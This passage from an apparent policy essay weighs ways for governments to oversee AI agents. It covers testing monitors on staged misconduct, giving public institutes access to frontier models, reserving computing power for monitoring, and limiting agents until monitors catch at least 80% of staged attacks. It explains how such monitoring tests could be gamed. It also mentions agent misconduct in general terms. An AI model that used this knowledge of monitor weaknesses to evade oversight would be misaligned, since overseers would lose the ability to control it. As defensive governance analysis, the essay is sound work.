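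The institute should also test each rented monitor on staged cases involving agents from the monitor's own developer and from other companies. If the monitor catches 80% of the misconduct by other companies' agents but only 60% of the misconduct by its developer's agents, the institute needs another monitor for that developer's agents, whatever the reason for the difference.

### Giving overseers the newest models

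One proposal is to give public overseers access to models as strong as the agents they oversee. Once a company's staff began relying on its newest model, the company would have to let a public institute use that model too, with enough computing power for tests and monitoring. METR's exercise in early 2026 is a precedent, since four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models.

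The computing cost would be small for the companies. Security is a better objection, because each additional organisation with access gives thieves another target, and governments in several countries might demand the same right. The institute could work on the company's own servers to limit the risk of theft, but the company could then watch the institute's work more easily.

The arrangement could also lead to capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it regulates. An institute whose staff depend on a company's favours may soften a critical report to keep receiving those favours. A legal right to access would make this less likely than a voluntary agreement. The argument about less regulated rivals seems weak here, since letting an institute use a model needn't delay the model's release.

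### Reserving computing power for monitoring

A government could require companies to use a set share of their computing power for monitoring. The computing power available for monitoring would then grow automatically as companies ran more agents, unlike an agency's budget.

A small share could pay for a lot of monitoring. In the earlier 200-step example, an agent that rereads its whole history at every step reads about 100 times as much as a monitor that reads the finished session once. If both use the same model, the review costs about 1% as much as the agent's reading. A 5% share would pay for five such reviews, or for a monitor that rereads the history before about one step in twenty. A real rule might need a higher percentage, because companies can reuse computation for repeated text, which makes the agent's reading cheaper and monitoring relatively more expensive.

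The rule's main weakness is that it measures spending rather than how much misconduct the monitors catch. A company could meet it by running a poor monitor five times. It could also count ordinary debugging as monitoring, and it would know much more than the regulator about where to draw the line between the two. Companies would probably lobby for a broad definition of monitoring.

The cost could also be large in absolute terms. A company that spent $10 billion a year running agents would owe $500 million under a 5% rule, and a rival in a country without the rule could charge slightly less, though the difference probably wouldn't decide which agent most customers use. I would start by requiring companies to report the share they already spend, because outsiders can't currently tell whether 5% would be a big increase or a cut.

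### Limiting agents that outgrow their monitors

The strictest proposal is to limit what a new agent may do until the company shows that its monitors can oversee it. For example, an agent might need human approval for every change to a live system until monitors caught at least 80% of staged attacks. Financial markets already have a milder version, where a broker can't send orders directly to an exchange without controls that block dangerous ones.

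This has a big advantage over a spending rule because it rewards results. It would also give companies a commercial reason to improve their monitors, since better monitoring would let them sell more capable agents sooner.

The test would have to be hard to game. If a monitor's true catch rate were 76% and the company had to reach 80% on 265 cases, it would have about a 7% chance of passing by luck. If the company could retake the test with fresh cases and report only its best result, it would have a roughly even chance of passing within ten attempts. A regulator would therefore need to count every attempt. It would also need to write the cases itself or have an independent assessor write them, because a company could otherwise choose attacks that its monitor already handles well.

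Companies would object, fairly, that delays are expensive and that a failed test might hold back a safe agent. Limiting only hard-to-reverse actions would let the agent do most of its work in the meantime, so a failed test would slow the company somewhat without keeping the whole product off the market.

Falling behind less regulated rivals is a more serious worry here than with the other two proposals. A rule that applied to everyone selling agents in a large market would treat domestic and foreign companies alike, as the rules for brokers do. It would do less about companies that use their best agents internally to speed up research. A careful company could fall months behind a foreign competitor that had no such limit, and the competitor's agents might then be the most capable and the least well monitored. Governments could reduce that risk by agreeing on a common test, but they would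 have to verify one another's results, which requires the same scarce experts and access to unreleased models.
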